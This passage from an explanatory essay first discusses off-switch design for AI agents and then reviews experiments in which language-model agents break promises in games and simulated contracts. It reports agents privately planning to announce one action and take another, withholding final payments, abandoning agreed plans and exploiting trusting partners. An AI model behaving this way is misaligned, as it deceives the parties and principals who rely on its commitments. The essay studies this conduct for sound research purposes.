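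The excuse should depend on what the principal reasonably believed when it stopped the agent. Suppose finishing had a one-in-five chance of costing outsiders 50, which is still 10 on average. If the court excused the principal only when the danger turned out to be real, the principal would pay 5 in four cases out of five, or 4 on average. That is more than the 3 it would save by stopping, so it would let the agent finish.

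Excusing the principal leaves the other party with a loss of 5, even if that party did nothing wrong. Insurance that both sides paid for in advance could cover such losses without discouraging anyone from using the off switch.

The agent shouldn't weigh the compensation when it decides whether to obey an order to stop. If no outsiders were harmed, an agent that counted the payment would calculate that finishing leaves its principal 2 better off than stopping. In the off-switch game with variance and β both equal to 1, it would wait for approval only if this gain were at most 0.5, so it would carry on without permission. The agent can warn the manager that cancelling will be expensive, but it should stop if she still tells it to. In an emergency, it should stop before giving the warning.

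Stopping an agent also needn't break its promises. If the manager switches off a faulty agent but still wants the brackets, an employee can receive them in June and pay the shop, which then has no loss to claim. The employee must be able to read the agent's record of its open promises to do this. Hudson mentions Carey and Everitt's related requirement that people be able to shut an agent down without causing harm, but Hudson's design doesn't meet it by itself.

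Paying afterwards doesn't help when the principal is bankrupt or when money can't repair the loss. Dai's objection is therefore most serious for agreements such as a promise by two governments not to attack each other. If either government can secretly redirect the system that monitors its forces, the system doesn't make that government's promise any more reliable. If neither can stop the system, both must live with its errors. The governments could let each side stop the system at any time, as long as a separate device immediately alerted the other side. Either government could then shut down a faulty system, and the other would have time to prepare.

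## How do current AI agents treat the commitments they make?

The machine shop has less need for courts, escrow or exit fees if the bicycle maker's agent would keep its commitments without them. Several experiments from 2026 gave AI agents the chance to profit by breaking a promise.

### Promises that cost nothing to break

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six simple games for three to five players. In one game, each player starts with 5 tokens and puts some into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. The researchers told the model how many tokens it and the other players had publicly promised, and the model then chose its contribution in private. With three players, a model that promises 5 tokens but contributes none ends up with 2.5 more than if it had kept its promise, and each of the others ends up with 2.5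 less.

On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the most, at 68.2%. An agent that ignored its own promises would break two-thirds of them. This is because the researchers tried every promise the model could have made, and half the games offer two choices while the other half offer six, so the agent would keep its promise by chance one time in two or one time in six. GPT-5-mini, at 66.7%, and GPT-5, at 63.9%, were close to that rate.

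Some of these breaches hurt nobody. In another game, players on a joint project each earn $3 times the lowest effort anyone makes, minus $2 times their own effort. Suppose one player has promised an effort of 5 and another has promised 2. The first player loses $4 by keeping its promise and earns $2 by cutting its effort to 2, while the others earn the same either way. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when doing so would benefit them without making the group worse off.

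Shi and colleagues report a much lower rate, 38.4%, for breaches that benefit the model at the group's expense. They conclude that most models are less willing to profit when others lose. But this average seems to include games that offer few chances for such breaches. In the token game and a game about splitting a restaurant bill, every profitable breach hurts the group. The results for those two games imply that the models broke their promises about 70% of the time when they could profit from it, and so were nearly as willing to do so when others would lose.

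GPT-5.1 scored 20,428 of the models' explanations for how much awareness they showed of breaking a promise, and most scored low. This is weak evidence about what the models noticed, because they were asked only for an action and brief reasoning.

### Planned breaches and changes of mind

The researchers assigned the promises in those games, but *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let agents make their own. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, an agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would announce. It then made its announcement, saw everyone else's and chose its action. Afterwards it learned what the others had done and rated how much it trusted them.

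No model consistently kept or broke its promises across games. When all five agents ran on Claude, they kept every promise in the joint project game but broke 61.9% in a game where one player must volunteer to make a sacrifice for the group. Llama broke between 10.2% and 98.6% of its promises, depending on the game.

The restaurant game shows why the rate of broken promises alone can mislead. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who orders it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gains 3 if they all order cheap dishes and 2 if they all order expensive ones. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their promises in this game and all ordered expensive dishes. Llama agents broke 98.4%, but they announced expensive dishes and then ordered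 cheap ones, which left everyone better off.

In the games where agents broke the most promises, they had planned more than 90% of their breaches, with one action to announce and another to take already in their private plans. The prompt may have encouraged this by having separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches and mostly changed its mind after seeing the announcements.

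Repeated play made some agents more honest. In the restaurant game, Claude agents broke 100% of their promises in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% in every round. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 agents broke 10% of their promises in the first round and more than 30% by the fifth.

Agents sometimes became more honest without cooperating more. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the restaurant game, they began by promising to order cheap dishes and then ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were announcing that they would order the expensive ones. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned only 2 each. Such honesty would help the machine shop, which could avoid buying dies for an order it knew wasn't coming.

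An agent that trusted the others' promises could lose heavily. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents promised to do the same, but they then ordered the expensive one. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. It was much smaller in the other games, where one player's cooperation doesn't pass money so directly to the others.

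### Keeping a supply contract

ContractSim, the test in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, is closer to the bracket order. A customer and a caterer deal with each other for eleven weeks. The customer pays in the odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers dishes in the even weeks. In most versions, prices change, and ingredients spoil or arrive in smaller quantities than the caterer ordered.

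Each model received 180 ready-made contracts, to test how it carried out contracts separately from how it negotiated them. The other party was a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did. The table shows how often each model was the first to break the contract and the reasons for those breaches, which Claude Opus 5.5 judged from the models' reasoning and actions.

| Model and role | Broke the contract first | Deliberate | Poor planning | Misread the terms |
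|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 42% | 89% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 16% | 28% | 66% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, caterer | 29% | 50% | 32% | 18% |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually made the first five of its six payments and withheld the last one after all the food had arrived, when the caterer had nothing left to hold back. It ended up about 6% better off than a program that kept the contract. Its reasons are less certain than they appear in the table, because 63 of its 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

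As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 sometimes deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. Gemini's failures seem more innocent, because it usually meant to deliver but ran out of ingredients or cash. It earned 17% less than the program that kept the contract.

The breach rate stayed about the same as the chance of being able to fulfil the contract rose from 55% to 95%, so difficult contracts don't explain most of the breaches. Instructions made a much larger difference. Breach rates fell to 13.1% or less when agents were told either not to break the contract first or that they might lose future deals with the same partner if they did.

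Profits also fell. When agents received both messages, customers did about as well as the program that kept its contracts, but caterers did much worse. Keeping promises can't fully explain the caterers' lower profits, because the program kept its promises too. The caterers may have planned badly or spent too much on making sure they could deliver.

The models were better at responding to someone else's breach. When the other side broke the contract first, the models stopped performing in at least 89.5% of cases. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 was sometimes slow to stop and lost about $20 on average to customers that never paid.

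When the models negotiated their own contracts, a prompt led them to add more terms covering shortfalls. A contract could let the customer deduct missing dishes from the next payment, or let the caterer make up for them in the next delivery. But these terms did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. About 15% of the contracts negotiated without such prompts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. ContractSim doesn't allow messages or renegotiation after signing, so an agent in a bad contract can only perform it or break it.

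### Agreeing on one plan and carrying out another

Agents in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* can change their plans openly before acting. Two agents share a supply of resources, such as wood and stone, that they need for private projects. Each can send up to five messages before they submit their orders separately. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, neither earns anything.

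Suppose one agent says it will buy 4 units of silicon and no fibre, so its partner plans to use the fibre. If the first agent then orders 6 units of fibre without warning, the study counts this as agreement abandonment. Abandonment occurred in 17.1% of the 2,880 rounds, which were played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The rate was 41.7% in rounds where orders exceeded the supply and 7.4% in rounds where the pair achieved the best possible joint result. About three in five abandonments didn't cause an excess order, so the partner sometimes avoided the worst outcome.

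The transcripts showed two patterns. Some agents proposed a split and later worked out a new order without referring to what they had proposed. Others had their plan accepted and then switched to one that gave them more. The study doesn't report how common each pattern was.

Another test makes it unlikely that most of these agents simply misunderstood their partners' needs. The researchers let one pair of models see each other's full project requirements before the discussion. Rounds in which the agents held conflicting beliefs about the task fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

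These rates are approximate because a language model labelled the rounds. Its agreement with human annotators on abandonment was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This check covered only 40 rounds, and the annotators found abandonment in eight of them.

### What enforcement changes

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* compares unenforced promises with enforced contracts in CT-Bench, a board game. Two players cross a grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they can promise to supply chips for some of each other's steps. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left, so breaking a promise to supply a chip can leave it with 5 more points.

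Without enforcement, players failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 1% of the time, GPT-4.1 23% and Qwen3-30B 94%. The overall figure probably gives GPT-4.1 extra weight because it played each board five times and the other models played each board once. A plain average of the six models would be 37%.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In the coded version, a program automatically pays for the agreed squares, and a player without enough chips to pay scores zero. In the natural-language version, a language model rereads the negotiation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed step. In both versions, the player that made the promise no longer decides whether to pay.

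On boards where neither player could reach the goal alone, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and only 46% with a natural-language one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both players to finish. Players with coded contracts made up more of the difference through extra promises during the game, proposing an average of 3.0 per game, compared with 1.4 for players with natural-language contracts. When players with natural-language contracts refused an extra deal, 94% of the time they cited the contract as a reason they didn't need one, even though it didn't cover everything they needed.

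On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised that player's score by 68% but didn't significantly change the other player's. The other player could reach the goal alone but struggled to use this advantage to get a better deal. In 49% of the coded contracts on these boards, both players agreed to pay for the same number of squares.

### Selfishness, forgetting and honest failure

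If the bicycle maker's agent never pays for the brackets, it may have found a better use for the money, forgotten the order, misunderstood the terms or had a good reason to change its plans. A penalty would help if the agent had found a better use for the money, but much less if it had forgotten the order. Some experiments can separate these explanations better than others.

| Experiment | Selfish breach | Forgetting | Misunderstanding | Justified revision |
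|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot games | Visible from the payoffs | Unlikely, because the prompt repeats the promise | Partly visible from costly mistakes | No way to warn the others |
| Repeated games | Partly visible from private plans | Unlikely, because the prompt repeats the promise | Not measured | No way to warn the others before acting |
| ContractSim | Judged from the agent's reasoning | Not separated from poor planning | Judged from the agent's reasoning | No messages after signing |
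| Resource negotiation | Seen in transcripts but not counted | Seen in transcripts but not counted | Counted separately | Excluded if the agent announces it |
| CT-Bench | Mixed with inability to pay | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

ContractSim gives the clearest evidence of selfish breach, because the agent's reasoning often shows that it knew what it owed and chose to keep the money. CT-Bench can't distinguish a player that refuses to pay from one that has run out of chips. This affects how to interpret Qwen3-30B's 94%, because promising chips it doesn't have is more like an assistant promising a reminder it can't send than a selfish breach.

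When models in the one-shot games could break a promise in a way that left both themselves and the group worse off, they did so 19.3% of the time. Some of these breaches look like mistakes, as when a model catches so many fish that the lake collapses and nobody earns anything. Others may be gambles that failed, such as refusing to volunteer in the hope that somebody else will.

Wei and colleagues' experiment on releases detects forgetting better because it includes runs in which nobody cancels the promise and the agent has no reason to drop it.

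Justified revision is the hardest behavior to find in these experiments. None of the five in the table reports how often agents ask for a release or propose new terms after making a deal. In the one-shot games, an agent that cuts its effort from 5 to 2 without hurting anyone still counts as breaking its promise, because it can't tell the others first. The resource negotiation comes closest to measuring justified revision. In 23.8% of rounds, the agents noticed a misunderstanding or conflict and repaired it, but the language model and the human annotators labeling the rounds agreed only weakly on which ones qualified.

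### How far the results apply

The one-shot games, the repeated games and ContractSim all instructed agents to maximise their own results, and CT-Bench scored players only on their own points. Under such instructions, an agent that breaks an unenforced promise may be doing what it was told. The results are still relevant because a company might well tell a purchasing agent to get the lowest price and never mention keeping its word. But a sentence or two in ContractSim's prompt greatly changed the agents' behaviour, and the machine shop can't see what the bicycle maker has told its agent. None of these experiments shows what agents do when they aren't told to maximise their own results. When Yao and colleagues removed that instruction from their hold-up game, sellers made the same choices, but the game tested whether they would invest, not whether they would keep a promise.

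The agents in the one-shot games and the main ContractSim tests were also assigned their promises rather than making them. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. Agents in the repeated games often broke promises they had written themselves, which offers some support, but those games used different models and gave agents a separate step for planning what to say.

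Changing a contract's subject and the sums involved can affect how often an agent breaks it. The ContractSim researchers rewrote their catering contract as one for hotel cleaning, with every sum 100 times larger, and as one for AI hosting, with every sum 1,000 times larger, but kept the quantities and risks the same. Across both roles, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of catering games, 44% of cleaning games and 57% of hosting games. Gemini's rate hardly changed. Because the story and the sums changed together, either could explain the difference for Claude.

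The experiments also lack much of what restrains a real business. No customer can sue, and nobody loses real money by relying on a promise. In the one-shot games and the main ContractSim tests, agents dealt with a simulated other side. In the repeated games, agents could see who had broken a promise, but only for ten rounds. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates to estimate how often deployed systems deceive. No people played the same games, so the results don't show whether the agents are less reliable than people.

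The models tested are also getting old. CT-Bench used GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and even ContractSim's Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are older than the models in Yao and colleagues' experiment. Newer models may plan better and forget less, which would help with failures like Gemini's in the catering game, but they won't necessarily break fewer promises on purpose. Qwen3-30B kept the most promises in the one-shot games partly because it missed chances to gain by breaking them without hurting the group. It did so in about 27% of all cases, compared with about 1% for GPT-5-mini, which broke more than twice as many promises.
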